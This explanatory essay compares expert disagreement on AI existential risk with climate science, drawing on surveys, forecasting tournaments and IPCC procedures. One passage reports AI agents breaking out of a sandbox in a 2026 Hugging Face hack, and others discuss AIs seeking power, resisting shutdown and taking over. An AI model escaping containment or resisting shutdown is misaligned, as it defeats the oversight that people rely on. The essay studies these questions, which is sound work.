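On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, still a senior Anthropic employee, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

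Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He had long argued that a company could build AI carefully and still compete, but he now thought that safety work needed time to catch up, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies supported him.

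Amodei changed his mind more about the pace of development than about the danger, since he had given his 25% estimate a year earlier. Conitzer has moved further. At a conference in 2017, he was taken aback when a stranger opened a conversation by asking when he expected the "intelligence explosion", but nine years later he was writing about it seriously.

LeCun and Ng have hardly changed their views. LeCun put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1% in 2023, and in October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that large companies were exaggerating the danger to win rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He made a similar charge in September 2026, calling the warnings "much more science fiction than science".

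### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubts?

Researchers may disagree because sceptics don't know the argument they are rejecting. Field found that respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

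The first group knew less about AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek survival and resources whatever the goal. Only 21% of all respondents knew that idea well or fairly well. (The study's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it.) Of those who knew the idea, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

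These percentages come from small groups. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of them is about four people. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

Causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, including an excerpt from Russell and a dramatic account of rapid AI progress, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Participants answered the same questions before and afterwards, and their views barely changed. That counts against the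 simplest version of the first explanation, that hearing the argument would make sceptics worry. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people remained at that stage, or about 22 per text.

Unfamiliarity is an even worse explanation for the split among the most prominent researchers. LeCun has argued with Hinton and Bengio for years and knows what they think.

### Company researchers and academics

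Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. They agreed more than the public dispute might suggest. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. They differed over how easily such self-improvement could happen. Most company researchers saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas.

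AI researchers' workplaces treat AI risk very differently. A company researcher said that leaders raise worries about it themselves and encourage staff to discuss them. A PhD student said that an academic who brings them up risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Conitzer traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when AI researchers had a bad reputation because their predecessors had promised too much. Researchers responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that AI companies there focus mainly on applications. The professor also said that people on Chinese social media consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away.

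Company researchers may have better evidence. One who had since left described watching AI improve year after year while the arguments for why it would stall "turned out to be false". But interviewees also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, the companies attract believers as well as produce them. People who have left a company are a useful check because they saw the same progress but no longer work among believers. The four in this study held mixed views about how clear the path is, but they are too few to settle the question.

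The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. Where researchers work also doesn't explain the best-known disagreement, between LeCun and Bengio. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the companies in the study's leading group, while Bengio has spent most of his career at a university.

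### What each side has to gain

Sceptics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger for profit. Jordan thinks a company about to go public would like to be able to excuse missed targets by claiming to be saving humanity. Marcus believes that the companies are sincere but that investors "toss in billions more" after every warning. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

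These accusations are hard to reconcile with LeCun's complaint that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Axios notes that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Admitting then that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is an unusual way to attract investors. Ng sees the wave of warnings as a campaign, but reporters at The Next Web found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating.

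Sceptics have interests too. LeCun founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if investors believe those models have reached their limits. One researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoid the subject of AGI for fear of losing funding. Such motives may affect what people on both sides emphasise, but they don't show who is right.

Conitzer uses game theory to show how people could sincerely fear a technology and still keep building it. Suppose each of two companies gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, and each project does expected damage *r* to both companies. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

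A company is better off by 1 − *r* if it starts, whatever its rival does. When *r* is between ½ and 1, each company therefore has a reason to start, although both would prefer that neither did. At *r* = ¾, for example, both start and each ends up with −½. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

If *r* is greater than 1, starting hurts the company itself, and a company that believes this should stop. That changes if the dangers from separate projects don't add together, for instance because one project would be enough to destroy everything. In that case, with *r* = 1.5, a company whose rival has already started gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by holding back. Continuing to build is therefore weak evidence that someone's fear is fake. The rival's project is a poor defence for building when no rival has started, because both companies do best if neither starts.

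### Debates that changed few minds

Hearing each other's arguments does not seem to bring the two sides much closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament, participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, exchanged arguments over several months, and could earn money by persuading others. Their estimates hardly converged, and they remained furthest apart on AI.

In a later adversarial collaboration, reported in 2024, the institute had the concerned and sceptical groups study the question together for eight weeks. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources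 and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. So much of their disagreement was about how soon such things could happen.

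The groups also began with different comparisons. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction is very rare. The concerned participants noted that when a more capable species arrives, less capable ones often die out. Field's two clusters divide similarly, between people who think of AI as a tool and those who think of it as something more like a species. These starting points can change how people interpret new evidence. After the Hugging Face hack, LeCun saw a badly built tool, while others saw an agent slipping out of control.

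Most of the sceptics in the collaboration were superforecasters, not AI specialists, so these experiments don't prove that every AI researcher is as hard to persuade. Hinton, Bengio and Conitzer all became more worried as AI improved, which suggests that new capabilities can persuade people when arguments have not.

### A young field with no agreed test

AI researchers have no agreed model for turning facts about current systems into a probability of catastrophe, and there have been no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Climate scientists in the 1970s disagreed about whether the planet would warm or cool, but they agreed on the basic physics, and temperature measurements later showed who was right.

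Researchers can't easily rely on the better forecasters, because a forecaster's accuracy depends on what they were predicting. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, described the world he expected in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. A forecast of catastrophe depends on both what AI will be able to do and how people will respond.

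Even people who share the worry may have different events in mind. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at a meeting run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from repairing security flaws to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that members were imagining three different outcomes:

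1. AI hacks computers and proves theorems far better than today's systems but stays largely in the digital world.
2. AI acts directly in the physical world, for instance by running factories full of robots, but people can still follow its reasoning.
3. AI thinks in ways that people cannot grasp at all, much as a dog cannot weigh up a move to Japan.

Conitzer does not know how anyone would show which of these is most likely. If researchers who fear the same technology haven't agreed on what it would do, a survey that collects one probability from each of them combines answers about different futures.

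All this supports Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's view that the field is immature. That immaturity is a reason to distrust both Roman Yampolskiy's 99% and Ng's one in 10 million, since justifying either figure would require detailed knowledge of machines that nobody has built. But it is not evidence that the danger is large or small.

Researchers now agree more about what AI can do. Conitzer observes that it is now very hard to find a specific task that they are sure AI will not manage soon. Some of his colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every mental task before long but, as far as he can tell, have not changed how they live.

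## How experts answer when both fields are asked about catastrophe

Climate scientists are nearly unanimous only about the cause of warming. When pollsters ask climate experts how far the planet will warm, how much harm that will do, or how likely an extreme outcome is, their answers vary widely, as do AI experts' answers about AI.

### How far the planet will warm

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in Earth's average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level and stays there. In 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. IPCC authors have revisited the estimate in every major assessment.

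| Assessment | Range | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None given |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 °C | 3 °C |

The IPCC's 1995 and 2001 reports kept the 1990 range. The 2007 report narrowed it slightly, but the 2013 report reversed that change and gave no central estimate, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. It took 42 years to halve the width of Charney's range. Newer methods can still give wide ranges. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity*, which uses patterns of sea-surface temperature to judge climate models, gives a range of 2.35 to 4.81 °C.

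The difficulty lies in feedbacks. Doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and clouds may change in ways that add to the warming or reduce it. If *f* is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks, then

climate sensitivity = 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − *f*).

An *f* of 0.5 gives 2.4 °C of warming, 0.6 gives 3 °C and 0.7 gives 4 °C. Each step of 0.1 adds more warming than the last, so modest uncertainty about clouds becomes large uncertainty about the upper end of the range. In the blog post *Say a little prior for me* (2009), a physicist worked through the feedbacks and thought that simple physics alone put most of the probability between 0.5 and 6 °C. He estimated that the IPCC's range at the time was narrower by a factor of only about 1.5.

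In interviews that Granger Morgan and David Keith published in 1995, all but one of 16 leading American climate scientists largely agreed about climate sensitivity. Each gave a full probability distribution, and *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US government's Climate Change Science Program, reproduces the results. The scientists differed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature gap between the poles and the equator. Climate scientists had discussed sensitivity far more, so some of the agreement may have come from hearing one another's numbers.

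Interviewers in this tradition first ask for the highest and lowest plausible values. They then propose a more extreme value and ask whether the expert can explain how it might happen. An expert who can explain it may widen the range, and the interviewer only then asks about the middle. This procedure is meant to counter overconfidence, which is common among experts. By contrast, the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey typed a number into an online form, and nobody questioned it.

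Warming also depends on future emissions. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, a 2024 poll of IPCC authors, found that 86% expected more than 2 °C this century and 58% thought the chance of exceeding 3 °C was at least even. Independent projections were lower, at about 2.7 °C under existing policies and 2.1 °C if every country met its current pledges and targets. Some respondents may expect the climate to respond more strongly than it does in the models, but others may doubt that governments will keep their promises. Atmospheric physicists are not specially trained to predict what governments will do, just as AI researchers are not specially trained to forecast how society will respond to their inventions.

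### What the warming would cost

In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus reported interviews with 19 people, including himself, about the damage warming would do. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists and five were natural scientists or engineers. He gave them three scenarios: warming of 3 °C by 2090, 6 °C by 2175, and 6 °C by 2090. For each, they gave a best guess, a low estimate and a high estimate of the loss of world output compared with a world without warming.

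The table shows the average best guesses for two of the scenarios, as reported by Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*.

| Group | 3 °C by 2090 | 6 °C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 who answered | 3.6% | 10.4% |

Individual best guesses ranged from no loss to 21% in the milder scenario and from 0.8% to 62% in the harsher one. The average estimate was lower for slower warming, falling from 10.4% if 6 °C arrived in 2090 to 6.1% if it arrived in 2175.

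The well-known gap between disciplines comes from very few people's answers. One natural scientist refused to give figures, amazed that economists would work out economic consequences from a single global temperature. The natural scientists' averages match the answers of just two people in the published table, one who said 5% for the milder scenario and one who said 21%. Among the environmental economists, a single answer of about 16% appears to have pulled up the average, while the others said less than 2%. The survey shows that informed people disagreed greatly, but it is weak evidence of what natural scientists in general believed.

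Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) exaggerate the survey's findings in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*. They state that the natural scientists expected 30 times as much damage as the mainstream economists did, but for the milder scenario the averages differ by a factor of about nine (13.0 ÷ 1.5). The factor of 30 seems to come from a separate question about the chance of a calamity, which the survey defined as a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world output.

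Part of the disagreement was about values. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected large losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, for example in damage to nature. One economist told Nordhaus, "I don't care about ants except for drugs." Someone who values species for their own sake will count a larger loss than this economist, even if both expect the same harm to species.

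The choice of expert matters a great deal for policy. Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy originally gave a recommended carbon tax of about $5 a ton in 1995. When Roughgarden and Schneider replaced its damage estimate with random draws from the surveyed experts' answers, the median recommended tax was $23, and one draw in twenty gave $193 or more. Stephen Schneider was not neutral, since he had been one of Nordhaus's respondents. But readers can check the arithmetic, and the high taxes come from giving weight to the most worried experts' answers instead of using a single best guess.

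Published studies, as opposed to interviews, once seemed to agree that climate damage would be small, but Keen and colleagues give a good reason to discount that agreement. Of the 18 studies that the IPCC cited in 2014, 11 followed a method from a 1991 paper by Nordhaus. That method treated about 87% of the American economy, including manufacturing, finance and government, as almost unaffected by climate change, apparently because the work happens indoors. Studies that share an assumption also share its errors, so their agreement does not meet Boaz Miller's proposed requirement that separate lines of evidence converge.

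Keen and his co-authors also object that these models leave out tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Nordhaus had cited a 2008 paper on tipping points to support a smooth damage curve, although that paper warned that several thresholds could be crossed this century. Its lead author, Timothy Lenton, is one of Keen's co-authors, which makes him a party to the dispute, though he is well placed to say what his own paper meant.

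Economists have since become more worried. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. According to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*, the respondents expected warming of 3 °C by 2090 to cost about 10% of GDP. That is nearly three times the 1994 average for the same scenario.

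### Asking directly about extreme losses

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that models of the climate and the economy reveal little about the worst outcomes. For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018), he asked experts about those outcomes, emailing 6,833 authors of highly cited publications on climate change in 2016. About 1,000 replied, and 534 responses remained after he removed unusable and outlying answers. That was a smaller share of those invited than took part in the 2023 survey of AI authors.

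Respondents assumed that governments would take no further steps to cut emissions. They gave the probability that by 2066 climate change would reduce world GDP by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, compared with a world without climate change. The curves Pindyck fitted to their answers implied about a 26% chance of a loss of at least 20%.

That figure and the 5% median for AI describe very different events, although the climate figure looks far more alarming. Pindyck told respondents to assume that the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year. Over 50 years, that growth would multiply the economy by about 2.7, so after a 20% loss it would still be more than twice its starting size (2.7 × 0.8 ≈ 2.2). A loss of that size would be nowhere near extinction, but it would be dreadful and would probably hurt poor people most.

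Experts' estimates of the *most likely* loss in 2066 ranged from 2% to 30%, even without the outliers. Economists averaged 10.0% and climate scientists 11.8%, much closer together than in 1994, although Pindyck did not fix a level of warming as Nordhaus had. Most of the disagreement was now within each discipline. People who felt more confident in their probabilities usually gave lower ones for the extreme losses, so some of the high answers may reflect ignorance more than a reasoned expectation of disaster. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* questions whether subjective probabilities can express all that scientists know and don't know. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to p(doom), since respondents asked for a percentage will give one whether or not they have any basis for it.

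Pindyck's respondents agreed much more about the remedy. Asked what would almost eliminate the chance of a 20% loss, most said that global emissions would have to fall by 1% to 3% a year. Skeptical Science's *95% consensus of expert economists* reports similar agreement in 2009, when 57% of climate economists wanted the United States to cut emissions whatever other countries did, and another 38% wanted cuts if many or all others joined in. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) surveyed 738 economists, who widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs.

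### Could climate change end civilisation?

*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 article by Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and ten co-authors, calls the possibility of worldwide collapse or human extinction from climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic". It proposes research into how warming could cause mass extinctions and kill huge numbers of people, and into how vulnerable societies are to chains of crises such as war and financial failure. The results would contribute to an "integrated catastrophe assessment" that also covers other global dangers.

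Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic climate scenarios but denied that researchers neglect them. They argued that IPCC reports and public debate already give too much weight to catastrophe, for example by relying on RCP8.5, a scenario with extremely high emissions. They also warned that exaggerating the chance of calamity carries risks. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that the risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

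This exchange was about how much attention the worst cases deserve, which people can dispute without giving a probability. The harder underlying disagreement is about indirect effects. Most economic models leave out war and mass migration, so a small predicted loss does not rule out collapse. A sceptic can reply that those crises would have to start with something the models do include, such as failed harvests or flooded cities, and are unlikely if that direct damage is modest. But a tipping point could make the direct damage much larger, and then the reply would fail.

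As in the argument about AI, both sides are reasoning about conditions that nobody has observed, and they differ over whether societies would adapt in time. Nobody seems to have run a survey comparable to AI Impacts' in which climate scientists estimate the probability that warming will end civilisation. If someone did, there is little reason to expect 97% of the scientists to agree.

### Where AI experts agree

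AI experts agree more when the question is less extreme. Most want more safety research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought AI would probably cause a deadly or very costly event by 2050. In 2022, the two groups had disagreed widely about the risk of extinction.

Both groups also saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62% forecast for 2050, that suggests roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. In written comments, both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would raise the risk of a much larger catastrophe because governments and societies would have less time to adapt.

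Matching medians can hide disagreement among individuals, so this is not a consensus like the one among climate scientists. Still, it makes sense that the groups' medians match here. Power failures, software faults and cyberattacks have happened many times, so forecasters can start from that record and estimate how AI will change it, which they cannot do for extinction.

### The same questions side by side

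The table gives the best available figure for each of the four levels of claim.

| Level | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism real? | 98.7% of confirmed climate experts said that warming is mostly due to human activity. | 54% of AI researchers considered the problem in Stuart Russell's argument very important or among the most important in the field. |
| How large will the effect be? | The IPCC's likely range is 2.5 to 4 °C for doubled carbon dioxide. Nordhaus's respondents expected 3 °C to cost between 0% and 21% of world output. | The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. No data on the overall size of the harm. |
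| How likely is catastrophe? | End of civilisation: no survey data. Loss of at least 20% of world GDP by 2066: about 26% in Pindyck's survey. | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment: median 5%. Death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100: median 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. |
| What should be done? | 95% of climate economists favoured American emissions cuts in 2009, 38% of them only if other countries joined. | 70% of AI researchers wanted a higher priority for safety research, but they were split over whether AI progress should be slower or faster. |

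The two fields are more alike in the lower rows of the table than the contrast between 97% and 5% suggests. Experts in both agree more readily on a precaution than on the size of the danger, and neither field has a settled probability for the worst case.

The main difference between the two fields is in the top row. Climate experts who expect very different losses at 3 °C of warming still use the same temperature records and physics of carbon dioxide. They can therefore identify where they disagree, which might be over crop yields, tipping points or the value of a species, and collect evidence about it. AI researchers often disagree from the start about whether a very capable system would seek power at all, and measurements of current systems have not settled that.

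### Are the incidents of 2026 changing this?

A worried AI researcher might reply that the missing evidence is now arriving, and that the leading example is the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. Since that incident, it is no longer plausible that AI agents could not break out of a sandbox, and sceptics such as Yann LeCun blame the sandbox's design instead.

An incident supports a mechanism only if rival explanations predict something different. For example, a brighter sun would warm the stratosphere, while added carbon dioxide cools it. The Hugging Face hack is less clear evidence, because agents that break into a computer to finish an assigned task may behave just like agents that have begun to value power or their own survival.

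Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving many models a range of harmless tasks in well-built sandboxes, with no reward for escaping, and recording how often each model tries to escape or resists being shut down. If better engineering drove that rate towards zero even as models grew more capable, LeCun would look right, but if the rate rose with capability despite the engineering, the case for worry would be much stronger. Developers would also have to report how many agents ran without trouble, because a rate can't be calculated from accidents alone.

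Such a record could narrow AI researchers' disagreement about the mechanism within a few years, since they can run experiments much faster than the planet warms. It would probably do less to narrow their disagreement about how likely catastrophe is. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration expected even one of their best tests to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Climate scientists had the basic physics in 1979 and still disagree about the worst case.

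## How official assessments report agreement and disagreement

Governments usually learn what experts think from assessments rather than polls. They commission specialists to read the published research and write a joint judgement of it. The IPCC has completed six assessments of climate change since 1990. AI has two international assessments, both much newer: the International AI Safety Report and the work of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

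### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, and the scientists who write its reports are volunteers who assess existing research. The procedures in IPCC (2013) have six main steps:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments decide whether to go ahead with it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses among them and other known experts, aiming for a range of scientific views as well as a balance of regions and of men and women.
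3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. They must identify competing views that have significant scientific support, together with the arguments for them.
4. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review a second. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who can't be its authors. The IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
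5. The authors finish the chapters and prepare a short Summary for Policymakers, on which governments comment in writing.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating each line.

The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to NEI Magazine. It cited more than 14,000 papers and received more than 70,000 review comments, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*.

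The last step is the most political because delegates can change the emphasis, although authors attend to make sure that any new wording still matches the chapters. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fuel producers weakened the message of a 2023 summary. That session ended 49 hours late, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reports that this led to complaints that it wasn't inclusive. But the process also makes it hard for governments to disown the result later, since their own delegates agreed to every line.

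### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use fixed terms to express how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales. For the confidence scale, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these ratings give a confidence level from "very low" to "very high". Agreement here is a judgement about the research literature, not the result of a poll of experts.

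On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

Both scales apply to a central finding of the 2021 report. In *Summary for Policymakers*, Allan, Arias and colleagues estimated that humans had warmed the planet by 1.07 °C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. Temperature records, climate models and the physics of greenhouse gases all support the estimate, so the evidence is robust and agreement is high. That judgment allowed the authors to attach a probability. "Likely" means that they saw at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies within the range. They didn't print a confidence level because, under the rules, a stated likelihood already implies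 high or very high confidence.

In the same summary, by contrast, Allan and colleagues found only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that humans had contributed to the loss of ice from Antarctica, and gave neither a confidence level nor a probability. Under the guidance, authors also should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, because a 50% chance is a claim about the world for which they need grounds.

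Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that authors applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* cites research in which readers assigned widely varying numbers to such words. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* observes that the ratings also often depend on expert judgement that another team could not easily repeat. Still, requiring authors to choose from a fixed list makes them commit to a rating and lets readers compare ratings from one report to the next.

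### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's statements about the human role in warming changed over 31 years. The table is based on the wordings McSweeney (2021) collected in *IPCC*, an article for Carbon Brief.

| Year | Statement in the summary |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Humans are capable of raising the average temperature by adding greenhouse gases. |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on climate. |
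| 2001 | Greenhouse gases *likely* caused most of the warming of the last 50 years. |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity *very likely* caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. |
| 2013 | Human influence was *extremely likely* (at least 95%) the dominant cause of that warming. |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. |

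The 1995 statement caused the fiercest dispute. At a meeting in Madrid that November, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a strong claim, and delegates settled on "discernible" after considering other adjectives. Ben Santer, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had led the work on the chapter behind the statement. After Madrid he revised the chapter in response to comments and removed its closing summary because the other chapters had none. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, of the George C. Marshall Institute, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. He listed deleted sentences, including one that said no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

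Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that the rules required authors to respond to comments, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Seitz was right that the text had changed after the meeting, but wrong to say this broke the rules. He did expose a weakness, since outsiders could not easily find out who had changed what and why. Under procedures that the IPCC adopted in 1999 and has since amended, authors must identify in writing any substantive change they make to a chapter after governments accept it, and may make one only to keep the chapter consistent with the approved summary. The rule still looks odd because authors can change a science chapter to match a negotiated summary, which makes it essential that they attend the negotiation.

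Later evidence is a better test of the 1995 statement than the quarrel over procedure. According to IPCC (2007), considerably more evidence accumulated over the following five years, and the conclusion in the 2001 assessment was much stronger. If Santer and his co-authors had exaggerated, one would expect it to have been weaker.

The 2021 wording is stronger than its predecessors because it drops all doubt, but weaker because it says only that humans have warmed the planet, not that they caused most of the warming. The human share can be worked out from the 1.07 °C estimate. Observed warming was 1.09 °C for a decade that began one year later, so humans caused practically all of it by the best estimate, and nearly three-quarters even at the bottom of the likely range. Government delegates helped strengthen the wording. Luxembourg proposed "unequivocal" at the approval session, and Saudi Arabia,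 China and India opposed it before Saudi Arabia accepted a version with a small edit.

### Two opposite complaints about consensus

Judith Curry and others argue that a body required to seek consensus will squeeze out dissent. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that old estimates can influence new ones too much. They suggested that each author write down a private judgement before discussion. This is only advice, and the IPCC does not publish individual judgements, so a reader can't tell whether a "likely" range reflects similar opinions or a compromise between very different ones.

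The history of the attribution statement counts against the more serious charge that the process manufactures agreement. If it did, we would expect the IPCC's claims to have run ahead of the research, but they lagged behind it. Citation patterns point to agreement by the early 1990s, yet in 1995 the IPCC wrote only that the balance of evidence "suggests" a human influence. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) attributes the slow pace partly to the reliance on consensus. The IPCC also included its critics. John Christy, later one of the five people who wrote the Department of Energy's report, was a lead author of the 2001 assessment, as was Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist who expects much less warming than most of his colleagues do. The lack of a central estimate for climate sensitivity in the 2013 assessment is further evidence against the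 charge.

Other critics think the IPCC is too cautious. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton University, and three co-authors argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the search for agreement had been vital to the IPCC's credibility but was now hiding extreme possibilities. Their main example was sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report gave 18 to 59 centimetres for the 2090s, which made the worst case look milder at a time when glaciologists were becoming more worried. The IPCC left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because its models couldn't simulate them. It stated this in the summary, but many readers remember only the range.

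Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer and Naomi Oreskes, proposed a broader explanation in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They reviewed past projections and found that scientists had underestimated change more often than they had exaggerated it. They attributed this to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic claim riskier for a scientist's reputation than an undramatic one.

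One counterexample to "least drama" is the 2007 assessment's badly sourced claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which was far too alarming. After the embarrassment, the IPCC invited an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a body formed by national science academies, and changed its procedures, as Hicks and Ward describe. Another counterexample is the heavy use of an extreme emissions scenario, which Matthew Burgess and his co-authors criticised. "Least drama" is therefore at most a tendency, since a projection can underestimate ice loss and also overestimate coal use.

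Later assessments of ice and ocean currents, though, moved the way Oppenheimer wanted. The IPCC's 2021 assessment said that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions are very high. In 2013 the IPCC had called a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents this century "very unlikely", meaning at most a 10% chance. McSweeney notes that in 2021 the IPCC had only "medium confidence" that this won't happen, and gave no probability because the evidence no longer seemed good enough for one. The next assessment will have a chapter on abrupt changes and unlikely but severe events, according to the outline in IPCC (2026).

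Both complaints can be right. When a group converges on the middle, it leaves out the views of authors who expect little change and of those who fear a great deal. Publishing the authors' private judgements alongside the joint one would answer both complaints and show how much of each range comes from disagreement.

### The International AI Safety Report

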